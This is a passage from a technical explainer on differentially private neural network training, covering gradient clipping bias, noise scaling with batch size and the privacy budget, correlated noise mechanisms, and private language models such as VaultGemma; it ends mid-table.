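When per-example gradients are not distributed symmetrically around their average, some bias can be unavoidable. Koloskova and colleagues assume only that the gradients' standard deviation around their average is at most s. They prove that clipped training can reduce the length of the true gradient to about min(s, s²/C), where C is the clipping threshold, and that for some datasets it cannot reduce it further. Smaller learning rates and longer training do not remove this bias. The result also covers DP-SGD, where larger batches reduce the random variation between batches but not the bias.

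The worst case constructed by Koloskova and colleagues closely resembles the nine-and-one example. The loss on about 7% of the data is lowest at one value of the parameter, and the loss on the other 93% is lowest at another. In the nine-and-one example, s is 3 and the true gradient at θ = 1/9 has length 0.89, whereas ordinary training would have brought it to zero. In their experiments on a simple artificial problem and a small classification dataset, a smaller learning rate led to a smaller final gradient without clipping, but not with it.

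Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, extend the analysis to gradients with heavier tails, where extreme lengths are so common that the standard deviation may be infinite. Earlier proofs for this setting let C grow with the number of training steps, which would require too much noise in private training. Vatan Khah and colleagues keep C fixed. They prove that, with high probability, the loss approaches its minimum at a rate of about 1/√K after K steps, but only until it reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a large enough C, the size of this neighbourhood without privacy noise is, up to a constant factor,

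R · s^α / C^(α−1) + L · R² · s^(2α) / C^(2α)

Here R is the distance from the starting point to the optimum, and L is the upper limit on how quickly the gradient can change. The exponent α lies between 1 and 2, with lower values allowing more extreme gradients, and s now measures spread in a way that depends on α. Doubling C halves the first term when α = 2 but reduces it by only about 30% when α = 1.5, so raising the threshold is less effective at removing the bias when gradients have heavy tails. Vatan Khah and colleagues prove a similar result for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks.

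These bounds cover the worst case and can be very loose. In the nine-and-one example with C = 5 and θ starting at 0, the first term is 1.8, but the loss ends about 0.1 above its minimum. The results show that a fixed threshold can leave a permanent error and how that error depends on C, but we cannot use them to predict how many points of accuracy a particular network loses.

### Clipping as a changed loss

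For some simple models, clipping is exactly equivalent to training with a different loss. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, prove this for convex generalized linear models, a family that includes linear regression and two-class logistic regression. In these models the loss on an example depends on the parameters only through one number z, a weighted sum of the example's features x. The proof idea is short:

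1. The gradient is the slope of the loss at z multiplied by x, so its length is the size of the slope times |x|.
2. Clipping therefore limits the slope to between −C/|x| and C/|x|.
3. The slope of a convex loss never decreases as z grows, and the same is true after limiting it.
4. The limited slope therefore belongs to another convex loss, which matches the original for well-fitted examples and continues as a straight line for badly fitted ones.

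In the nine-and-one example, the loss on the point at 10 when θ = 0 falls from 50 to 9.5. The total of the new losses is smallest at θ = 1/9, the same answer as before. Statisticians have long used losses of this shape, called Huber losses, to limit the effect of outliers.

In logistic regression, low clipping thresholds also affect ordinary examples. The gradient for an input x has length (1 − p)|x|, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. With |x| = 1 and a clipping threshold of C = 0.25, DP-SGD clips every example whose correct class gets less than 75%, including many that the model already classifies correctly. Song and colleagues construct a logistic regression problem in which any threshold below 1/4 leaves the training loss well above its minimum, however many examples there are. Without clipping, the excess loss of private training on the same problem shrinks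 in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

The equivalence does not hold for three or more classes. Song and colleagues prove that no reasonable function then has the clipped gradients as its gradient, and that the same is true for common neural networks. This happens because two parameter settings can give an example the same loss but different gradient lengths. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.4 in both. If one wrong class gets the other 0.6, the gradient has length 0.85|x|. If two wrong classes get 0.3 each, the length is 0.73|x|. Clipping shortens these gradients by different factors even though the loss is the same, so the clipped gradients cannot come from a single loss function. For neural networks, a loss with straight tails therefore only approximates clipping, although the limit of C on each example's gradient is exact.

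### Gradient lengths during training

The same calculation suggests that gradient lengths become more unequal as a network learns. For the last layer of a ten-class network, the gradient's length is the size of the prediction error multiplied by the length of the features entering that layer. At the start, the network gives every class a probability of about 10%, so all examples have similar errors. Once the network gives an image's correct class 99%, the error is close to 0.01. An image whose correct class gets only 1% has an error between 1.0 and 1.4, about a hundred times as large. Backpropagation passes this error to earlier layers, so gradients there also tend to shrink for well-fitted images and stay long for unfitted ones.

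In ordinary training, this difference helps the network learn rare images. As the gradients of common images shrink, the long gradients of rare images make up more of the average and so have more effect on the parameters. Under DP-SGD, the common images' gradients still shrink, but clipping limits the rare images' gradients to length C. Training can then settle at a point where small errors on many common images produce gradients that cancel the clipped gradients of a few rare ones, as it does at θ = 1/9.

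Few direct measurements of this process are available. Koloskova and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which gradients did not shrink to zero under DP-SGD and were longer for underrepresented classes. In *Automatic Clipping*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured the share of gradients that exceeded the threshold when they adapted pre-trained language models privately. The share was 100% at every step in text generation with GPT-2 and averaged about 20% to 60% in several text classification tasks. They expect clipping to be common because strong privacy allows only a limited number of steps, so many gradients never become short. Image networks trained from scratch may behave differently.

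A long gradient means that the network's prediction disagrees with the label, which can happen because the label is wrong or because the example is unusual. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" and a correctly labelled photograph of a rare kind of bird can both have long gradients throughout training, and DP-SGD clips both in the same way. In the nine-and-one example, the clipped estimate of 1/9 is better than 1 if the 10 is a typing error, but too low if the 10 is a real, uncommon value. Clipping can therefore help on data with many wrong labels and hurt on data with many rare but genuine cases, and some groups lose more accuracy than others as a result.

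### Very small thresholds

Many of the best private results use a clipping threshold C so small that DP-SGD clips most gradients. Bu and colleagues list thresholds of 0.1 for large language models and for CIFAR-10, and 1 for ImageNet. When C is smaller than the length of every gradient, clipping becomes normalisation, which keeps each gradient's direction and sets its length to C. An image that the network already classifies with near certainty then counts as much as one that it gets completely wrong.

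In this regime, the clipped gradients and the noise are both proportional to C, so doubling C has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. This helps explain why accuracy can be so sensitive to C. Bu and colleagues reproduced an ImageNet experiment in which the best accuracy was 45%. With the same learning rate, doubling C reduced accuracy to 31%, and quadrupling it reduced accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

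Pure normalisation has a drawback that Bu and colleagues call the "lazy region". Gradients from different classes can cancel even though the true gradient is far from zero, as with the points at −3 and 3. Their method, automatic clipping, removes C and replaces each gradient g with

g / (|g| + 0.01)

Automatic clipping rescales a gradient of length 10 to 0.999, one of length 0.1 to 0.91, and one of length 0.001 to 0.09. Longer gradients therefore stay longer than shorter ones, and the rescaled length still approaches zero as the original does. Bu and colleagues prove that the true gradient shrinks to zero as fast as in ordinary SGD, but they assume symmetric gradients. The nine-and-one example violates that assumption, and automatic clipping does worse on it than standard clipping with C = 1. Training settles at about θ = 0.001, so the rare point has almost no effect.

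| Test accuracy | ε | Standard clipping | Automatic clipping | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 98.04% | 98.15% | 99.11% |
| FashionMNIST (greyscale images of clothing, 10 classes) | 3 | 86.04% | 86.36% | 89.57% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained features | 2 | 92.44% | 92.70% | 94.42% |
| ImageNette (10 ImageNet classes) | 8 | 60.29% | 60.71% | 71.11% |

Automatic clipping improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Bu and colleagues' image experiments. They describe it as better on every dataset, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap on MNIST and ImageNette. The more certain benefit is that researchers no longer have to search for a good clipping threshold C. The small difference in accuracy also suggests that a well-chosen standard threshold already discards most of the information in gradient lengths, at least on these tasks.

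### Adapting the clipping to the data

Another approach is to adjust the threshold during training. Quantile clipping keeps updating C so that a fixed share of the current gradients, for example 80%, are shorter than C. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) shows that this method has a bias similar to that of a constant threshold. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the bias never disappears, and studies a schedule that gradually changes the share of gradients above the threshold.

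Quantile clipping can make the bias worse. In the nine-and-one example, the nine common gradients all have length θ, so an 80% quantile sets C = θ. The clipped sum is 9θ − θ = 8θ, which is zero only at θ = 0, so the rare point has no effect on the result. A quantile above 90% would leave the rare point's gradient unclipped and give the correct answer of 1, but C would then be about 9, and the noise would grow in proportion.

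*GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) changes the shape of the clipping region. Standard DP-SGD clips gradients to the same length in every direction and adds equal noise to every parameter, even if the gradients vary much more in some directions than in others. GeoClip first subtracts an estimate of the average gradient. It then rotates and rescales the result, clips it to length 1, adds noise, and reverses the transformation. It estimates the average and the directions of variation from the noisy gradients released in earlier steps, so the adjustment uses no extra privacy budget.

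GeoClip's transformation minimises the noise for a given upper limit on the probability of clipping. Suppose the gradients have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another. For the same limit, treating both directions equally gives a total noise variance proportional to 2 × (100 + 1) = 202, while GeoClip's transformation gives (√100 + √1)² = 121, about 40% less. Gilani and colleagues report that GeoClip outperforms other adaptive clipping methods on tabular and image data. It is less obviously useful for rare examples, because before clipping it magnifies directions in which gradients vary little, and those could include directions that matter only to a handful of images.

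Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, re-ran eleven recent methods for private training. Their results were consistent with all eleven papers in the original settings, but only seven of the methods fully achieved their claimed improvements on other datasets or networks.

### Network architecture

A network's design affects the length of its gradients, and therefore how much clipping removes. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. The gradient for a layer's weights is proportional to that layer's inputs, so large outputs from one layer produce long gradients in the next.

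In *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2020), Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues found that the first-layer activations of a ReLU network on MNIST grew to about three times as large under DP-SGD as in ordinary training. When they replaced ReLU with tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, the activations returned to about their usual size.

| Test accuracy | ε | DP-SGD, ReLU | DP-SGD, tanh | ReLU without privacy |
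|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 2.7 | 81.9% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.53 | 61.6% | 66.2% | 76.6% |

Replacing ReLU with tanh closed more than half of the accuracy gap to non-private training on MNIST and FashionMNIST and almost a third of it on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training, the two activations were equally accurate on MNIST and within 0.1 points of each other on FashionMNIST, so tanh's advantage on those datasets is specific to private training. Tanh was also more accurate at every ε in one set of runs where both networks had the same clipping threshold and noise multiplier. Papernot and colleagues attribute the advantage to tanh's shorter gradients, from which clipping removes less. That is plausible, but they did not run clipping without noise, so the experiment cannot rule out that tanh also tolerates noise better.

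Batch normalization, a standard network component, does not work with DP-SGD. It rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over the current batch, which usually makes training faster and more stable but also makes each example's gradient depend on the other examples in the batch. Removing one image from a batch of 100 would then change the other 99 gradients too. Each of those clipped gradients could change by up to 2C, so the sum could shift by as much as 199C instead of C, and the noise would no longer be large enough to hide the missing image. The network also stores the means and variances for later use, which would release information about the training images without any noise.

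Researchers therefore use alternatives that treat each image separately. Bu and colleagues, for instance, used group normalization, which computes the mean and variance over groups of units within a single image. Removing batch normalization does not necessarily lower accuracy by itself. De and colleagues' modified ResNet-50 matches the standard version in ordinary training without batch normalization.

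## How does the added noise limit learning?

Consider a network with a million parameters, a noise multiplier of σ = 1, a clipping threshold of C = 1 and batches of B = 1,000 examples. The noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B = 0.001. With d independent coordinates, the whole noise vector is about √d times as long:

σC√d / B = 1 × 1 × 1,000 / 1,000 = 1

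The clipped average can't be longer than C = 1, and it reaches that length only if every example in the batch has the same clipped gradient. Per-example gradients usually point in different directions, so the average might have a length of 0.1, and the noise is then ten times as long as the average. In a network with 100 million parameters, the noise would be another ten times longer, but the average still couldn't be longer than 1.

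Learning still works because the signal points in one direction and the noise is spread over a million. Along the signal's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.001, a hundredth of the signal's length of 0.1. The rest of the noise moves the parameters perpendicular to the signal. The noise also partly cancels from step to step, so its total length after T steps is about √T instead of T. If the signal keeps its direction, its total length is 0.1T. The two totals are equal after 100 steps, and after 10,000 steps the signal's total is 1,000 and the noise's is 100.

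### The cost in loss

Sideways movement raises the loss because the loss surface curves. The curvature h in a direction is the rate at which the slope changes along it, and moving a distance x from the lowest point raises the loss by hx²/2. Let s = σC/B be the noise per coordinate, η the learning rate and g the true gradient. Ignoring clipping and the curvature along g itself, one step changes the loss on average by about

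−η|g|² + η²s²(h₁ + … + h_d)/2

The first term is progress and the second is the damage from noise. In the example, with |g| = 0.1 and a curvature of 1 in every direction, the step lowers the loss only if η is below about 0.02, compared with 2 without noise. A smaller learning rate reduces the damage faster than the progress, but training then needs more steps.

The gradient g shrinks as the loss falls, but the noise does not, so at a fixed learning rate progress eventually stops. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, each step shrinks the displacement in a given direction by a factor of 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise of size ηs, where η is the learning rate, h is the curvature in that direction, and s is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. The two effects balance when the displacement has variance ηs²/(2h), which adds ηs²/4 to the loss. This amount does not depend on curvature because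 noise pushes the parameters further in flatter directions, where the same displacement raises the loss less. Over all d directions, the loss settles about ηs²d/4 above its minimum.

Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, derive a formula for the loss throughout training in linear models with a squared-error loss. It adds the loss that noiseless training in tiny steps would reach, a part from the random choice of examples, and a part from privacy noise. With a constant learning rate and no penalty on large parameters, the privacy part settles at the same ηs²d/4. The sampling part is proportional to the current loss, so privacy noise also increases the sampling noise. In a simulation with 1,000 parameters and 1,500 examples, the measured loss closely followed the formula. Each increase in σ,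 from 1 to 1.25 to 1.5, raised the loss throughout training and the level at which it settled. The analysis covers one pass through the data without clipping, so it isolates the effect of noise but doesn't predict the accuracy of an image network.

### Steps, batches and the privacy budget

More steps would average out more noise if σ could stay the same, but the privacy budget doesn't allow that. Sander and colleagues give a short argument. Over T steps, one example enters about qT batches and adds at most C/B to the average each time, for a total of qTC/B. Along the same direction, the noise adds up to √T · σC/B. The ratio of the two is q√T/σ, which is why ε follows that quantity when σ is large enough. With r = q√T/(√2 σ),

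ε ≈ r² + 2r√ln(1/δ)

For their best ImageNet run (q ≈ 0.026, T = 18,000, σ = 2.5 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷), this formula gives an ε of about 8.2, and the proper accountant gives 8.0.

To keep ε fixed, σ must grow in proportion to q√T, so four times as many steps require twice as much noise in each step. The accumulated noise then grows as √T × √T = T. The signal also grows at most in proportion to T, so longer training no longer improves the signal-to-noise ratio. Extra steps still help the network follow a curved path to a good solution, but they use up privacy budget, so the best number of steps is a compromise.

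Substituting σ ∝ q√T into s = σC/B, with q = B/N, gives

s ∝ C√T / N

For a fixed number of steps, a larger batch requires a proportionally larger σ, so the noise in the averaged gradient stays the same. If the number of epochs is fixed instead, a larger batch means fewer steps, and the noise per step falls as 1/√B, so quadrupling the batch size halves it. This is the usual reason private training uses very large batches.

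Larger batches help less than they seem to, because training then takes fewer steps and each step must move the weights further. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) compares k steps at batch size B with one step at batch size kB and k times the learning rate. The larger batch makes the noise variance in the average k times smaller, but the larger learning rate multiplies it by k². The one large step therefore adds k times the noise variance of a single small step, the same total as the k small steps. The curvature of the loss also limits how far the learning rate can rise.

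Sander and colleagues tested the trade-off between steps and batch size in two ImageNet runs, both with σ = 2.5 and ε ≈ 8. Training for 72,000 steps with batches of 16,384 gave 36.1% accuracy. Training for 18,000 steps with batches of 32,768 gave 39.2% and needed half the computation. Trial runs that used less computation suggest that the best number of steps is near 18,000. In these trials, compared with 72,000 steps, accuracy was 1.3 points higher with 18,000 steps, 6.2 points lower with 9,000 and 1.9 points lower with 288,000.

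### When σ is too small

The formula for ε gives too low a value when σ is small. In the settings that Sander and colleagues plotted, it holds for σ above about 2. As σ falls below that, the gap between the true ε and the formula grows, and near σ = 0.5 the true ε rises steeply, which they call a "privacy wall". At σ = 0.25, a training example with a gradient of length C shifts the clipped sum by four standard deviations of the noise in any step that includes it. An attacker who sees every step can detect that step, even if the example is rarely included.

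The stronger argument for large batches is that they allow better privacy with the same noise in the averaged gradient. A run with a batch of 128 and σ = 0.02 has about the same noise in its averaged gradient as one with a batch of 16,384 and σ = 2.5. The networks learn in much the same way, so Sander and colleagues used such small runs to tune their settings with less computation, but the small runs provide no meaningful privacy. Increasing the batch and σ together moves training away from the range where a small reduction in σ greatly weakens privacy. Once σ is above about 4, increasing both further mostly adds computation.

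Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a lower limit on σ. They consider one epoch of M steps in which each example appears in exactly one batch. An attacker who knows all the other gradients can subtract them, which leaves M random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. If the example was in the data, one of these numbers is shifted by up to 1/σ. The largest of M purely random numbers is typically a little below √(2 ln M), so a shift larger than that tends to stand out. The attacker only has to check whether the largest number is unusually large. Either σ satisfies

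σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or this attacker does much better than chance. On ImageNet with batches of 256, M is about 5,000 and the limit is 0.24. Below it, an attacker who starts with even odds can be right about 73% of the time. The limit falls very slowly as M grows, to 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion images. For randomly sampled batches, the same limit on σ applies, but the guaranteed advantage over chance is about 63% as large.

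A σ above the limit does not guarantee good privacy. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the limit is 0.29, and training with that σ gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25 epochs.

Ertan and van Dijk also report that noise at the limit severely reduces accuracy. A standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 epochs with batches of 128, and from 79.5% to 61.9% with batches of 512. These drops are weaker evidence than the theorem because the private runs also clipped gradients, while the comparison runs did not, and both used optimizer settings tuned for training without noise. The small batches matter too, because training depends on σ/B, which is 0.0023 when σ = 0.29 and B = 128. Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run used a σ nine times as large, but its batch of 4,096 lowered σ/B to 0.0006, and it reached 85.3% after initial training on synthetic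 images. Since a larger batch can compensate for a larger σ, the theorem mainly limits how little computation private training can use.

### More training data

Because the noise s is proportional to C√T/N, doubling the number of training examples halves it at the same ε and number of steps. Sander and colleagues measured the effect on privacy by training on 25,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same batch size (4,096), σ (3) and number of steps (2,500). The larger set lowered ε from 13.7 to 7.1 and raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.0%. The noise was the same in both runs, so the extra accuracy came from more varied data.

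Data and computation have to grow together to keep reducing the noise. If N grows while the batch size stays the same, q falls and the budget permits a smaller σ, but once σ approaches the wall, more data hardly reduces the noise. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the accounting formulas alone in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. Raising only the batch size, only the data or only ε had diminishing returns, while raising the batch size together with either the data or ε steadily reduced the noise.

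### Weak features and late training

Noise does the most damage to features that have little effect on the average loss. In a linear model, the curvature of the loss along a feature's weight is the average squared value of that feature. A feature that equals 1 in every image gives a curvature of 1, and one that equals 1 in only 1% of images and 0 elsewhere gives a curvature of 0.01. The noise in a weight settles at a variance of ηs²/(2h), where η is the learning rate, s is the standard deviation of the gradient noise and h is the curvature, so the noise in the rarer feature's weight has ten times the standard deviation. If the correct weight is smaller than that standard deviation, the learned value is mostly noise.

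*Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) likewise explains that noise builds up in directions of low curvature h because the gradient there is too weak to undo earlier noise. Lowering the learning rate η would reduce the spread, but a weak feature takes about 1/(ηh) steps to learn, and at a fixed ε, training for more steps requires more noise in each step. Theorists who study rare examples express this comparison between feature and noise as a feature-to-noise ratio.

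The noise also hurts late training. At the start, many images produce similar gradients, so the averaged gradient is long. As the network learns the common patterns, the gradient shrinks, but the noise stays the same size. In ordinary training, the random variation between batches shrinks too, so a large network can settle at parameters that fit every training image. Under DP-SGD, the noise would push a network away from such parameters at the next step, moving it a distance of ηs√d in a random direction.

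Most of the images left to fit at this stage are unusual. In the example with a batch of 1,000, one such image can move the average gradient by at most 0.001, which is the same size as the typical noise in that direction. The noise therefore tends to keep training accuracy below 100%, which helps explain why Abadi and colleagues saw little gap between training and test accuracy.

### Making the noise cancel itself

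DP-SGD draws new noise at every step, independently of earlier draws. An alternative is to add noise that partly cancels what earlier steps added. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, give a simple version. If zₜ is the fresh noise at step t, the algorithm adds

zₜ − λzₜ₋₁

where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives DP-SGD. This helps because, at a constant learning rate, the parameters depend on the running sum of all gradients so far, so errors in individual gradients matter less than errors in the sum. Each zₜ is later mostly subtracted, and only a fraction 1 − λ of it remains in the sum.

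Stronger cancellation requires larger fresh noise for the same privacy guarantee, because the outputs of neighbouring steps share noise, which an attacker can exploit. The trade-off is still favourable. Over n steps, the squared error in the running sum grows in proportion to n with independent noise, but only as √n with λ = 1 − 1/√n. For n = 10,000, this reduces the squared error about a hundredfold, although each gradient becomes about ten times as noisy. More elaborate schedules reduce the growth to a power of ln n. In a 40-step illustration with one of these schedules, the typical error of the running sum fell from 6.02 with independent noise to 2.34, while the error of a single gradient rose from 1.10 to 1.70.

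These comparisons assume that each example is used only once. They also do not account for random sampling, which lowers the amount of independent noise DP-SGD needs, so the advantage in ordinary multi-epoch training can be smaller.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues prove that correlated noise has an advantage over independent noise in linear regression with one pass through the data. With independent noise, the loss plateau is proportional to η × d, where d is the number of parameters. With their correlated noise, it is proportional to η² × the effective dimension, apart from logarithmic factors. The effective dimension is the sum of all curvatures divided by the largest one. If 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 999,900 have a curvature of 0.0001, d is a million but the effective dimension is only about 200. They also prove that no other pattern of correlation can do substantially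 better. They first analyze regression without clipping, then extend the analysis to clipped training under further assumptions. In their experiments on image and text classification, the method beat other private methods that need similar amounts of computation. According to Pillutla and colleagues, correlated noise was also used to train the first production neural network announced with a formal privacy guarantee for the user data it was trained on.

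### Private language models

The largest tests of these trade-offs use language models, whose datasets and batches can be far bigger than those in image classification. McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They then fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and σ/B to predict the best settings for a given privacy budget, dataset and amount of computation.

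The best private models are much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations for training, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. This fits the calculation at the start of the section, since extra parameters make the noise vector longer while clipping limits the signal. McKenna and colleagues find that private training with ε between 1 and 10 typically works best with 1,000 to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, compared with the usual advice of 20 for ordinary training.

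Extra computation also stops helping at some point. With 100 million training examples and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations, because larger batches no longer reduce the noise. Well-chosen settings still needed 5 to 100 times less computation than plausible alternatives. The effect of larger batches was inferred from σ/B in experiments with batches of only 1,024, which may understate their benefit.

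Google used a refined version of these laws to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and σ = 0.614. Because the batch is so large, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of only about 0.04C, despite the model's size. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The simple formula for ε can fail badly at small σ. For VaultGemma, with 13 trillion tokens of training data, it would give about 0.14, far below the reported bound of 2.

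| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Noise accounts for only part of the performance gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma's training also clips gradients and follows the older Gemma 2 recipe. The gap is widest on trivia questions, which depend on specific facts that may appear in few training texts.

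*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in factual accuracy, measured by FactScore, the share of statements in a model's text that a reference source supports. VaultGemma scored 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science, while Gemma 3 scored 51.9% and 50.4%.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether VaultGemma reproduces its training text by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. It produced no exact or near-exact matches, while every earlier Gemma model and Gemma 3 produced some.

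## Tested separately, which does more damage, clipping or noise?

At realistic privacy budgets, noise usually lowers accuracy more than clipping does, but mostly because clipping keeps the gradients too small to outweigh the noise. Clipping alone tends to lower accuracy by a few points if researchers re-tune the learning rate, and in one study noise alone did not lower it at all. Adding noise to clipped training has reduced accuracy by 6 to more than 50 points.

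### Four ways to train the same network

The natural way to compare the two is to train the same network four times: with ordinary SGD, with clipping only, with noise only, and with both. Only the network trained with both is private.

Testing clipping and noise separately may not show how much of the total accuracy loss each one causes. Suppose a network reaches 90% with ordinary training, 87% with clipping only, 88% with noise only and 70% with both. If we add clipping first, it lowers accuracy by 3 points and noise then lowers it by 17. If we add noise first, it lowers accuracy by 2 points and clipping then lowers it by 18. Both calculations are correct, because 15 of the 20 points are lost only when clipping and noise are combined.

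The clipping-only run is hard to interpret without re-tuning the learning rate, because a small C also shortens each step. Kurakin and colleagues found that lowering C and raising the learning rate by the same factor keeps accuracy about the same, although very large learning rates can make training unstable. De and colleagues divide the clipped gradients by C so that the learning rate alone sets the step size. With this change, the accuracy of their Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 depended much less on C, and the best learning rate was the same for every C up to 1.

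The result of the noise-only run depends on a fairly arbitrary choice of C. The noise has standard deviation σC, and without clipping, C only sets the size of the noise. Halving C would therefore halve the noise in this run, while DP-SGD with half the C and twice the learning rate would behave much as before. Without clipping, the averaged gradient can also grow during training, which makes the signal stronger relative to the noise than it is in DP-SGD. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) reports this for a network with 25 million parameters, trained on ImageNet with noise but no clipping. The experiment does show that clipping alone does not explain why small batches give better accuracy than large ones at the same σ/B, because this also happened without clipping.

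### Evidence that clipping does more damage

In *Inference and Interference*, Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) on CIFAR-10 with either clipping alone (C = 1) or noise alone (σ = 2.4). Used together, these settings would give ε = 1. The noise-only network reached the same final test accuracy as ordinary SGD. The clipping-only network did clearly worse, because its progress slowed after the first few epochs as its gradients grew longer. All the runs used the same learning rate, so the shorter steps that clipping causes may explain part of the gap.

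Their explanation is that ordinary training can recover from noise. If noise moves the parameters to a worse place, the gradients become longer and produce larger corrective steps, but clipping limits the size of those steps. A smaller experiment fits this explanation. From random starting parameters, Watson and colleagues took five steps on one fixed batch with each method. Clipping and noise each slowed the fall in the loss, and DP-SGD did much worse than either. When they started from a network already trained for 10 epochs, the gradients ended up longest in the two runs with clipping. Clipping removes more from longer gradients, so the damage can compound.

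Watson and colleagues also tested when the damage happens, by switching between SGD and DP-SGD partway through training at ε ≈ 7. Networks that switched from DP-SGD to SGD recovered, while the loss of those that switched from SGD to DP-SGD rose to about the level of networks trained with DP-SGD throughout. This counts against the idea that DP-SGD mainly does its damage early in training, but it does not separate clipping from noise, because each switch adds or removes both.

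Pruning, which removes a network's smallest weights, reduced the damage. Watson and colleagues first trained the network without privacy, removed the small weights, reset the rest to their starting values and then trained with DP-SGD. They report that this improved test accuracy by around 23% at ε = 1. But the first training run used the private CIFAR-10 images, so the stated ε does not cover it. Choosing which weights to remove with CIFAR-100 images instead avoided this problem and still improved accuracy. The best pruning level was 0.7. In the paper's discussion, this is the share of weights removed, but in its formal definition, it is the share kept.

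Pruning raised the final accuracy of clipping-only training. With noise only, it sped up training but did not raise the final accuracy. Watson and colleagues explain the first result with a ratio R, the average squared distance of the per-example gradients from their mean, divided by the squared length of the mean. If C is shorter than every gradient, the clipped average has a component of at least

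C · (1 − R/2)

along the true gradient. A smaller R therefore guarantees better alignment, but the bound guarantees nothing once R reaches 2. If every gradient has length 1 and their average has length 0.1, R is 99. Watson and colleagues showed that pruning lowers R on an artificial dataset, so the accuracy results are better evidence for pruning than the theorem is.

### Evidence that noise does more damage

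Kurakin and colleagues got the opposite result with the same type of network on ImageNet. They trained for 10 epochs with C = 1 and batches of 1,024, and tuned the learning rate for each noise level.

| ImageNet accuracy | No clipping or noise | Clipping, almost no noise | σ = 0.0028 | σ = 0.028 | σ = 0.28 | σ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | none | 10¹⁵ | 10⁹ | about 10⁷ | 71 | 4.6 |
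| ResNet-18 | 58.7% | 56.4% | 55.4% | 45.7% | 11.3% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 2.4% |

Clipping alone lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for ResNet-18 and 3.5 for ResNet-50. Noise alone, at ε = 4.6, lowered it by more than 50 points for both. Noise did more damage because it was longer than the gradient. With 11 million parameters and σ = 0.56, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about 1.8, while clipping keeps the average no longer than 1. At σ = 0.028, the noise has a length of only 0.09.

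These runs probably understate the damage from clipping. Ten epochs is short, since the same ResNet-18 reaches 70.8% after 90 epochs of ordinary training, and clipping does more harm later in training. The runs also overstate the damage from noise in good private training, which uses much larger batches. The 39.2% ImageNet result from 2022 used σ = 2.5 and batches of 32,768, so its σ/B was 0.00008, which falls between Kurakin and colleagues' runs at σ = 0.28 (σ/B = 0.0003, 11.3% accuracy) and σ = 0.028 (σ/B = 0.00003, 45.7%).

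The comparison is more even on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8, Tang and colleagues' network was 10 points less accurate than an ordinary Wide ResNet. Noise accounts for about 6 of those points, and clipping and other differences in training account for the rest.

In tests, language models also lose a lot of accuracy when noise is added to clipping. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares clipping-only and private versions of the same models on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

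| Model | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|
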